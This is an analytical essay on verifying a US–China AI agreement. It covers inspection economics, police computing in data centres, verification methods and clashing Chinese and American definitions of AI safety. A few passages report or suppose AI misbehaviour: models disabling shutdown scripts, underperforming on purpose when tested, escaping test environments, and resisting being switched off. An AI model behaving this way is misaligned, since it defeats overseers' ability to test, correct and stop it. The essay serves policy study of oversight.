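Supporters of the separability thesis can reply that the most useful evidence about a large AI programme doesn't depend on a free press. A training cluster draws a great deal of power, needs cooling and uses chips from a concentrated supply chain. Satellites can photograph the buildings, foreign suppliers have records of what they sold, and inspectors can enter by agreement.

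The Cold War offers some evidence that other countries can assess a secretive state's weapons without help from its press. In 1960 Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union, and within about a year satellite photographs had helped to show that the United States was well ahead. The false alarm also harmed the Soviet Union by encouraging the Americans to build more missiles. Kokeyev and Androsov acknowledge this effect when they write that secrecy often led to decisions based on the "worst version" of the facts.

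For AI, though, outside observation can't show what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues conclude that without cooperation, states can learn little more than the broad outlines of each other's investment in computing and electric power.

A small calculation shows when the missing human sources would matter. Suppose that technical monitoring catches a breach in time with probability a, and that human sources independently do so with probability h. The chance that at least one succeeds is

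p = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − h)

Let h be 0.25 in an open society and 0.05 in a closed one. For a huge training run in a known data centre, a might be 0.4. Then p is 0.55 in the open society and 0.43 in the closed one, both above the required 0.3. For a smaller or better hidden programme, a might be only 0.1. Then p is about 0.33 in the open society and 0.15 in the closed one, so the closed society's government would gain by cheating because the loss of human sources brings p below 0.3.

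These numbers are also invented, and the formula treats human and technical sources as independent. In practice, inspectors can use a tip to decide which building to visit, which makes informants more valuable than the formula implies. The formula also ignores delay, and people often speak only months or years after the event. Daley argues that finding a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning. For a training limit, many whistleblowers would come forward too late to count towards p.

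On balance, the reply is most convincing for limits on very large, visible projects, provided that the inspections take place. It is much less convincing for promises about conduct inside a laboratory, such as running safety tests honestly or reporting an accident, because the evidence for those is mostly what people there know and what they write in internal messages.

### What the open side gives away

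Chinese analysts can already read American lawsuits, planning applications, congressional hearings and interviews with disgruntled former employees, while American analysts get much less of this kind of information from China. If the two countries signed an agreement with equal inspection rights, the Americans would therefore learn more from each visit to a Chinese data centre than the Chinese would from a visit to an American one.

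American officials could fairly complain that their country had been giving away information without getting anything in return, and Chinese officials that a treaty with formally equal terms would make them reveal more secrets than they learned. Khrushchev had the same complaint as the Chinese officials, as Bohr had predicted.

Daley describes how such a dispute can keep escalating. A state that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, which makes the other side less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement on the other side cite that uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which increase the first state's fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse because analysts can infer more from the data inspectors collect. A government with a great deal to hide from its own people will probably enter this cycle sooner, since an inspector's report could also reach its citizens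 through the press.

American openness raises the chance that China would detect an American breach, which gives Beijing a reason to believe American promises. If the United States published less until China published more, it would give up this source of credibility. Bohr wanted the countries that were ahead to offer openness first, but neither Roosevelt's government nor Truman's took his advice.

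Open societies can also keep very large secrets. Bohr was among the world's leading nuclear physicists, yet he knew nothing of the joint American and British bomb project until he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and the British told him. The Soviet government learned of it from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, while the American press kept quiet under wartime censorship. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents about the program to journalists in 2013. He has lived in Russia ever since because the American government charged him under the Espionage Act.

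An American engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a classified training run would risk prison under the same law. The openness that makes the United States easier to check comes mostly from private companies doing unclassified work. If Washington moved its most advanced AI projects into secret military programmes, Chinese analysts would lose much of what they can now learn without inspections, and would have nearly as much reason as the Americans to insist on inspectors.

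## Inspecting data centres that also serve the police

A data centre that trains AI models may also be used to search camera footage for a wanted man or scan messages for signs of a protest. A state might keep inspectors out to protect that police work, even if it were obeying a limit on training.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because of problems like this. An inspected state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but whatever else the inspectors see may help its rival attack or outbuild it.

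### A floor and a ceiling

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. In each round, the monitoring state offers a settlement of their dispute, and the other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm. Arming costs k and succeeds in that round with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ, which is low if it relies on satellites and spies and higher if it has inspectors on site.

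The deal ends if the attempt succeeds or the other side detects it. The arming state then loses S, the most that its rival could afford to offer it for complying. Let G be what it gains by arming successfully. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal can hold if

λG − k ≤ (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S

The left side is the expected profit from cheating and the right side is the expected loss. If λ is 0.1, G is 20, k is 0.5 and S is 4, the expected profit is 1.5, and the expected loss equals it when τ is about 0.31. This value of τ is the floor, the least monitoring that will deter cheating. If satellites and spies provide only 0.2, the deal needs inspectors.

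There is also a ceiling. Inspectors may learn so much about a state's weaknesses that their own government would rather exploit them than keep the deal, and a state that foresees this will refuse them so much access. Suppose the danger begins when τ reaches 0.5. Any inspections that put τ between 0.31 and 0.5 would then satisfy both sides. But if the buildings also contain other secrets, inspectors pick up more of them for each bit of assurance they gain. The ceiling might fall to 0.25, and no level of inspection would then be both convincing and safe. (These numbers are illustrative, like those in the earlier examples.)

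In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could look everywhere without doing any harm. This is probably too hopeful for AI, since looking everywhere is harder with software than with missiles. But it means the linkage thesis could hold even if the Chinese government had no wish to break an agreement, because police computers could still obstruct one by making inspections more dangerous to accept. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections in general to be riskier at sites "involved in internal regime security".

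### Saddam Hussein's palaces

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end those programmes.

Weapons inspectors in Iraq wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also wanted to question the Special Security Office, which protected Saddam and had hidden the weapons programmes. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security. The United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger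 the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Their suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and Saddam did plan to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. But Saddam would have turned away the same inspectors whether he was protecting his bodyguards' secrets or a bomb. If China closed part of a data centre, citing internal security, American analysts would face the same ambiguity.

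Iraq is also an extreme case, since Saddam had good reason to think the inspectors' government was trying to remove him. China is far stronger and has nuclear weapons, so a leak from its police files would threaten its leadership less directly.

Democracies also refuse inspections to protect their secrets. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its forces partly because it had let some stocks of war material run dangerously low, and a minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because they limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch.

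American and Soviet negotiators found a better solution for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed intrusive inspections at only one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, not anything the Americans could use in a war. Some police secrecy may also mostly hide waste and incompetence.

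Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how large the races were, not how often fear of inspectors kept them going, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. Still, the Iraqi evidence is unusually direct because it includes what Iraq's leaders said to each other in private.

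### Where AI computing fits

When a forbidden use is hard to distinguish from a permitted one, inspectors have to look more closely, so they need more access to verify compliance. But a state will probably accept less access if the technology is integrated into many of its activities, because inspectors would see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

Civilian and military nuclear fuel plants are hard to tell apart, since the same equipment can supply a power station or a bomb. But the plants contain few other secrets, so most countries have accepted inspectors. In the 1970s, peaceful and military spacecraft also became hard to tell apart, because a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. Inspections could have exposed other secrets too, since armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites for many other things. American and Soviet efforts to limit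 anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

Daley considers frontier computing harder to monitor than fixed missiles but easier than biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. A large cluster is easy to spot, but it may serve research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once, so a forbidden training run is hard to distinguish from permitted work.

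Inspecting an AI data centre could expose secrets even if the police did not use it, since any AI company wants to keep its methods from foreign competitors. If the police do use it, inspections could also expose names, watch lists and informants, and the security ministry can refuse access. A company might accept inspectors in return for access to a foreign market, but the ministry has no such incentive.

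### How much computing the police need

Much surveillance takes little computing. Many cameras use small vision models that run on a chip in the camera or on a server nearby. If each of the 290,000 cameras reportedly connected to the City Brain in Pudong sent ten frames a second to a model that uses 10¹¹ operations per frame, the total would be 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. An advanced AI chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, so about 700 chips would be enough for all the cameras.

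Censorship with a large language model would need more computing power, but still not a huge cluster. For each token (a word or part of one), DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, which takes roughly 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. At that rate, processing 10 billion 100-token messages a day would occupy about 2,100 chips.

If a model of the same size could read images, and looked at one frame a second from every camera in Pudong at 1,000 tokens a frame, it would need about 54,000 chips for that one district. If the police used small models to screen the frames and passed on one in a hundred, the large model would need about 540 chips. These are rough estimates based on assumed workloads, but they suggest that the overlap with frontier computing depends mainly on whether police forces start using large models to watch video continuously. Ryan and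 colleagues judged that generative AI was still at an early stage in Chinese policing, so this use remains a future possibility.

The location of these systems matters as much as their size. Chinese police forces have built their own "police clouds" on networks separate from the public internet, and inspectors could probably leave the smaller ones alone. Overlap with frontier training is likely to be greatest for censorship, because Chinese platforms have to filter what their users post. ByteDance and Tencent both filter posts and train large models, and could do both on the same machines. Such overlap is plausible, but there seems to be no reliable public account of how often police or censorship systems share a building with frontier training.

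### A closed hall with 30,000 chips

Imagine a site with 100,000 chips, of which the government closes 30,000 to inspectors on grounds of internal security. With the same assumptions about speed and use, the closed chips could perform this many operations in 90 days:

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁵

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The closed hall could perform that many in about 96 days. If a treaty set the same limit, inspectors could account for every operation on the other 70,000 chips and still miss a breach.

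*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so a state could not hide a shared data centre of that size. But finding it doesn't help if nobody can check what it is doing. The paper starts from the principle that any facility that could be used to break an agreement must be under some form of control. An exemption for the police would violate that principle.

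A much smaller exemption would be safer. With 3,000 chips, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take more than two and a half years, yet that number would cover both the small camera models and the message censorship in the examples above. The limit would have to apply to the whole country, because ten exempt sites with 3,000 chips each would have 30,000 in total, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. The limit would also have to shrink over time, even though the police would presumably be asking for more chips. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, 3,000 chips could do in two years' time what 27,000 do today.

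A government that wanted to cheat might hide chips elsewhere rather than use a police exemption. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in identified facilities. It attributed about 1.12 million chips to China but could not identify the companies that owned them. The 30,000 chips in the closed hall would be less than 3 per cent of those. As dangerous training comes to need less computing, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other forms of enforcement do. A police exemption therefore widens an existing gap in inspection, and removing the exemption would leave the rest of that gap.

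Some proposals would allow no exemption. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries that would cap the size of training runs until developers can proceed safely. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. A Chinese security ministry would probably regard that as a demand to show inspectors its files or stop using its computers.

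### Checking the chips without reading the files

Inspectors need to know only whether the police chips are training a frontier model, not whom the police are looking for. Several methods could rule out such training without exposing much else. The readiness assessments below come mainly from Harack and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The entries on what the police might give away are inferences.

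| Method | What inspectors learn | What the police might give away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether the declared chips are still there | How much computing the police have | Possible now, with physical access |
| Limiting network speed | Whether the chips could train a large model together | How the hall's network is laid out | Likely to need only minor changes to existing technology |
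| Checking records of work | Whether the chips ran what the operator declared | Models and queries, if inspectors can read them | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether hidden data passed an agreed test | Very little in theory | Some parts exist, but a full system would take years |
| Managed access | Whatever the two sides agree to show | Anything inspectors notice by accident | Familiar from arms control, but new to AI clusters |

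The simplest method is for inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Chips could also report their own location by exchanging timed signals with servers in known places. Nobody would have to enter the building, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be ready in about a year for checking where American chips are and who is using them, and suggests that these could also help monitor an international agreement. But China would be unlikely to trust a system run by the American agency that restricts its chip purchases.

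A limit on network speed suits police work best. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model answering text queries sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Under the assumptions above, one such group would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the slow connections would prevent groups from working together efficiently. The police could keep running their models, and inspectors would not need to see the queries.

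Limiting a data hall's connections to prevent AI training is harder if the hall processes police camera footage, because video needs a fast incoming connection. A tight limit on outgoing data alone might be enough, since the police mainly need short alerts, while training across halls requires groups of chips to send each other their results. The limit would have to tighten as developers learned to train with less communication.

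Inspectors can learn more by checking records of what the chips did. The operator logs every chip's work, and inspectors re-run a sample on another computer to see whether the results match. For a company's training run, this exposes trade secrets, but for police work it could mean loading a watch list onto a machine that foreigners helped to build. One alternative, discussed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is to record a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster.

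Cryptography could let inspectors check how a data centre is used without seeing its data. In the system that Harack and colleagues describe, the hardware first produces a commitment, a short string that is tied to the data but doesn't reveal it. The operator later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and neither can read from. There, the commitment is used to prove that the data is the same, and an agreed program tests it. The inspectors see only the result, such as "no training run above the limit".

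Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, which suggests the idea has some appeal in China. But both sides would still need physical access to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. A police ministry would also have to trust its most sensitive files to the secure features of current chips, which Scher and Thiergart warn may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

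New equipment outside the chips may be easier to trust. Leading-edge chips are too complex for anyone to check their whole structure without destroying them. The two sides could jointly build simpler devices for the network cables, which might take several months of concentrated work.

Managed access means agreeing in advance on what inspectors may see. Before a visit, the police might clear the servers' memory and cover the screens, or they might let inspectors choose which racks to examine but not when. Daley wants agreements to go further and let the inspected state audit what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability", and admits it is still conjecture that anyone could achieve it against a hostile government.

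Keeping the police out of frontier data centres is simpler than any of these methods. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities beside sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can enter later without causing alarm. A separate police building would still need a limit on its chips, but the government could open its main training sites to inspectors. China and the United States could both start separating these facilities before they reach any agreement, although sharing machines often costs less.

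Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that these tools could be ready within a few years, and demand for them has grown since. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* in the newsletter amodo.

American and Chinese researchers have also begun to describe the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods differ in maturity and that finding ones both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. For police computing, those authorities would have to include the security ministries, which seem likely to be the hardest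 to persuade.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better tools could make inspecting these sites harder, because software that finds a forbidden training run in a site's records can also find other things in them. Regular reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a list of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is in a crisis. Police records could be even more revealing, since foreign analysts might learn of unrest in a province from a sudden rise in police computing there before any newspaper reported it.

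A small example shows how better tools could end a deal. Suppose inspectors receive a share x of a site's records, which gives analysts a 0.6x chance of detecting a breach. If the agreement requires a chance of at least 0.3, x must be at least 50 per cent. Suppose too that the harm from leaked secrets is 100x on some scale, and that the inspected state will tolerate no more than 60. Then x can't exceed 60 per cent, so the two sides can agree on any share between 50 and 60 per cent.

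If better AI raises the chance of detection to 0.72x, where x is the share of records handed over, inspectors would need 42 per cent of the records. But if it also raises the harm from exposed secrets to 150x, the inspected state will hand over no more than 40 per cent, so no deal is possible even though monitoring has improved. If the harm rose only to 120x, the state would hand over up to 50 per cent and a deal would still be possible. Better tools therefore prevent agreement only if they increase the harm from exposed secrets considerably more than they increase the chance of detecting cheating.

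Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about technology. They suggest that arms control became more common in the later twentieth century partly because satellites and electronic eavesdropping let states watch each other without sending inspectors. Their point holds for missile silos, which satellites can count, but is less reassuring for AI, because the best evidence of what a chip is doing comes from inside the building, where gathering it could also expose everything else. Daley's worry therefore seems justified, though nobody has measured how quickly either kind of exposure is growing.

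Testing could help settle this before negotiations begin. Daley points to the seismologists and other experts who spent two decades developing methods for detecting nuclear tests. Many of those methods later became part of the test ban treaty's monitoring system. He thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles. American and Chinese engineers could, for example, try the proposed methods on a cluster processing invented police data and see how much an outsider could learn.

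### Secret computing in the United States

American negotiators would also want to keep some data centre halls closed to inspectors. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to provide up to $9 billion of cloud computing, some of it for classified work. Google also trains some of the world's best AI models. To see all of its chips, Chinese inspectors would have to enter places where American intelligence agencies may be working.

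Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses a supercomputer called El Capitan for classified nuclear weapons work. It has more than 40,000 advanced chips, each about as fast as those in the closed hall. On the same assumptions, El Capitan's chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days. The United States would certainly ask for an exemption for El Capitan, and that exemption would be larger than the one for the imaginary Chinese police hall.

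Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA report on the same difficulty. The CIA warned that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union conceal less but would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Any secret use of a data centre can obstruct inspections in this way, even if it is unrelated to controlling the population.

The Chinese police hall might be easier to deal with than El Capitan. Police forces mostly run finished models, which can work on small groups of chips with slow connections between the groups, so most police work could continue under a limit on network speed. The same limit would make El Capitan useless for its main job, because simulating a nuclear explosion requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. China's own weapons laboratories would object to the limit for the same reason.

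## What each government counts as an AI danger

Even inspectors who could see every chip in a country would need to know what its government had promised. They could check a promise to stay below a set number of computing operations by counting them. But if the government had promised to make AI "safe", American inspectors might ask for tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, while their hosts might show them a list of banned political topics and sincerely believe they had kept the agreement.

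The Chinese word *anquan* makes this misunderstanding easy because it means both "safety" and "security". Officials use it for the survival of Communist Party rule as well as for the prevention of accidents. China's main standard for chatbots has "security" in its own English title, but translators at Georgetown University chose "safety" because they thought most of the text was about preventing accidents rather than sabotage.

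### What the Chinese standard measures

That standard is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. It comes from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies follow the standard when they test a model before filing it with the CAC.

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the image of the state, but also pornography and the promotion of terrorism. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harms to individuals, such as loss of privacy, and bad answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

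The standard limits "illegal and negative" content ("illegal and unhealthy" in the Georgetown translation), which mainly means anything in the first four groups. A company must check each source of training data, such as a website, both before and after collecting from it, and can't use the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or negative. Staff must also read at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole collection, and at least 96 per cent of them must be free of all 31 risks. Software helps check at least a tenth of the collection, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) merges the source check with the staff review when it describes a 4,000-item sample that rules out a source at 5 per cent.

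The company then tests the finished model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it should update monthly. In samples of 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set that includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

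These tests are better suited to censorship than to preventing a catastrophe. Suppose that 100 documents in a collection of 10 million explain how to make a virus deadlier. A random sample of 4,000 would include at least one of them only about 4 per cent of the time. Even if it did, the collection would probably pass, because up to 160 of the sampled items can be bad. A 90 per cent pass mark might also be tolerable when the failures are disloyal answers, but not when they are recipes for nerve gas.

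One sentence in TC260-003 covers graver dangers. It tells companies to pay attention to AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to AI that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark. The national standard based on TC260-003, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the main numbers but has no similar sentence, perhaps because it is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion and the drafters left catastrophic risks to other documents. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped draft both standards alongside Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. DeepSeek also helped draft the later one.

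### Ideology and catastrophe in the same framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework, voluntary guidance that TC260 updates every September, gives much more space to the graver dangers. Version 2.0, from 2025, covers threats to "social stability, public safety, and ideological safety" (quoted in Wong and Fedasiuk) as well as catastrophic risks, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes in detail. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. To prevent loss of control, it recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

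The framework lists nearly thirty risks, and it isn't clear how the Party ranks them. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

The same tools can serve both censorship and safety. A company that already filters mentions of the 1989 Tiananmen protests out of its training data could also filter out instructions for growing anthrax. Censorship therefore gives Chinese companies practice at one useful safety measure. But a foreign inspector checking that the filter blocked those instructions might also see the political blacklist, which the CAC would want to keep private.

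TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further on loss of control. It describes reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also warns that AI capable of improving itself could develop beyond what humans can predict and control, and calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk. This version is voluntary too, but regulators may follow it, according to a Chinese law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

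The document's list of safety risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. If both governments promised to "reduce AI safety risks", a Chinese diplomat could cite the document to accuse the United States of breaking the promise by refusing to sell advanced chips. Beijing could therefore exploit vague wording to accuse the United States as well as to excuse its own conduct.

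### Keeping a vague promise by censoring more

Critics of an agreement fear that Beijing could meet a vague safety pledge by tightening censorship. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed a pledge that included safety testing, and some Western researchers saw it as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that 10 of the 17 had contributed to the national standard that lists 31 risks. A body central to drafting that standard also helped write a set of sample test questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

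The group also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek chatbots named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's named some but also praised official efforts.

A few answers from three chatbots show how little a vague pledge would rule out. If Beijing promised to "strengthen safety testing" and then added a thousand political questions to the test bank, it could truthfully report that it had kept the promise. The answers can't show what the companies meant by their own pledge, since a company can test for both disloyalty and weapons knowledge.

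This would make the agreement worth less to the United States even if China never lied. Suppose American officials put the chance of Chinese compliance at 0.6, above the 0.55 they needed in the earlier example. If they also see a 0.2 chance that China would comply only by censoring more, their chance of getting the restraint they wanted is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, which is below 0.55, so they should refuse.

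Vague wording also makes mistaken accusations more likely. In the earlier example, a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent was enough to make cheating worthwhile, and two governments that read the same clause differently could easily exceed that rate.

Joint standards might also make censorship look respectable. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang (2026) finds that China's proposals for global AI rules stress sovereignty and obedience to local law but do not mention free expression or access to information. She also cites research on a Ugandan chatbot, built from an Alibaba model, that softened criticism of Uganda's government. If Washington and Beijing published joint AI safety standards, other governments could cite them to justify making companies filter political speech.

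This is plausible, but most of the spread that Wang, Wong and Fedasiuk describe comes from trade. Chinese models are cheap, and governments that buy Chinese equipment may find it convenient to copy Chinese rules. That would continue without an agreement between the United States and China. An American signature on a document about "safety" would give those rules some prestige, but negotiators could avoid that by leaving content rules out of the text.

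### What Chinese leaders say about losing control

Supporters of separability reply that Chinese leaders fear the same catastrophes as everyone else and have said so publicly. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must keep improving their measures against loss of control, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would be "always under human control". Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects these and many similar statements. MIRI wants an international halt and chose encouraging statements, so we can't tell from its list how much loss of control matters to Chinese leaders compared with political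 security.

A speech to foreigners also commits a government to little. Guidance for its own officials is better evidence of its concerns, and Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 was meant mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of waiting a week for the meetings at the United Nations. It came with an official English translation, so foreigners were part of the intended audience. Still, a government only pretending to worry would have had little reason to include circuit breakers in advice to its own companies.

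"Loss of control" is ambiguous too. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the phrase for AI. It can mean that people lose the ability to steer a system, or that the system stops following set rules or human wishes. A chatbot that criticises the Party would fit the second meaning. Sheehan and Singer hint at this when they describe a fear that AI might escape human control and "therefore the party's".

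The best answer to these problems is to name specific capabilities. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) advised Britain to work with China on AI that terrorists could use for mass killing or that might act against its developers, and to stay away from China's content rules. In April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a similarly specific statement in London on AI-aided cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that people with limited skills might gain some state-level hacking methods within a year. Scientists can agree on such a text more easily than governments because they don't have to let anyone inspect their laboratories.

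### A vague clause and a precise one

Two invented clauses show how much the wording matters. The vague one resembles the Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both signed in 2023:

> Each government shall ensure that advanced AI is safe, trustworthy and under human control.

The precise one deals with a single danger, an AI system that can attack a power grid:

> No developer shall use a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations outside its test environment until it has run the model, with its safety refusals removed, on the 200 sealed tasks in the annex. If the model takes over the simulated power grid without human help in more than two tasks, the government shall keep the model in the test environment and inform the other government within 72 hours.

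| What happens | Under the vague clause | Under the precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| China adds 1,000 political questions to its chatbot tests | China can present this as compliance | Not covered |
| A Chinese company releases a very large model without running the grid tasks | Arguable, since it may have done other tests | A breach, shown by a missing or false test log |
| An American chatbot criticises the Communist Party | China could call the chatbot unsafe | Not covered |
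| The United States refuses to sell China advanced chips | China could call this a safety risk | Not covered |
| A model in a laboratory resists being switched off | Probably a breach, but the text names nobody to decide | Not covered, unless negotiators add another clause |

No log or measurement would settle a dispute about a breach of the vague clause. To check compliance with the precise clause, inspectors would need records of the training run and the test, and a way to rerun the test on the same model. The methods for checking data centres could supply much of this, but some aren't ready.

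Even the precise clause could lead to disputes. A model that can take over the grid in 5 per cent of attempts would almost certainly exceed the limit of two successes in 200 tasks. One that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts would exceed it about a third of the time, so a Chinese test and an American rerun could easily produce different results even if both were conducted honestly. Negotiators would have to specify in the text whose result counts. A model might also hide its abilities during the test, as Framework 3.0 acknowledges, so inspectors would need ways to detect that.

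As the last row of the table shows, a clause this precise misses every danger that negotiators didn't think of, and someone would have to update its tasks as models improve. For other dangers, negotiators could borrow language from documents such as *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the American research organisation METR based largely on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Tests for biological weapons would be harder to share, because the questions can reveal what a weapon-maker needs to know.

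### American terms change too

A Chinese negotiator would also have trouble pinning down what American terms mean. The government's centre for testing AI was called the AI Safety Institute under Joe Biden, until the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The White House has since named its talks with China after "super intelligence". A promise about super intelligence might not cover a weaker model that could still help someone attack a power grid, in which case the United States could keep its word while releasing the kind of system China fears.

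American officials have also mixed politics with technical testing. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. When the renamed centre tested DeepSeek's models that autumn, it measured how easily an attacker could hijack them and how often they repeated Communist Party narratives. Neither step stops Americans from using a chatbot their government dislikes, so the resemblance to Chinese censorship is limited. But both governments would have reason to keep political content out of a shared definition of safety.

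### Tyranny as a catastrophe

A narrow agreement that stops terrorists from making viruses but ignores AI-enabled tyranny may also leave out one of the main dangers. If AI let a government rule by force permanently, with no prospect of reform or revolt, the result might be a catastrophe on the scale of those the agreement was meant to prevent.

ASPI's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues for the wider definition. It says Silicon Valley uses "AI safety" to mean stopping chatbots from encouraging crime or self-harm, and overlooks abuse by governments. It calls on democracies to treat human rights and civil liberties as central to AI safety, and adds that companies in open societies could follow the same path as Chinese ones if profit alone guided them. ASPI's evidence on Chinese policing shows serious abuse, but it doesn't show that AI will make the abuse permanent.

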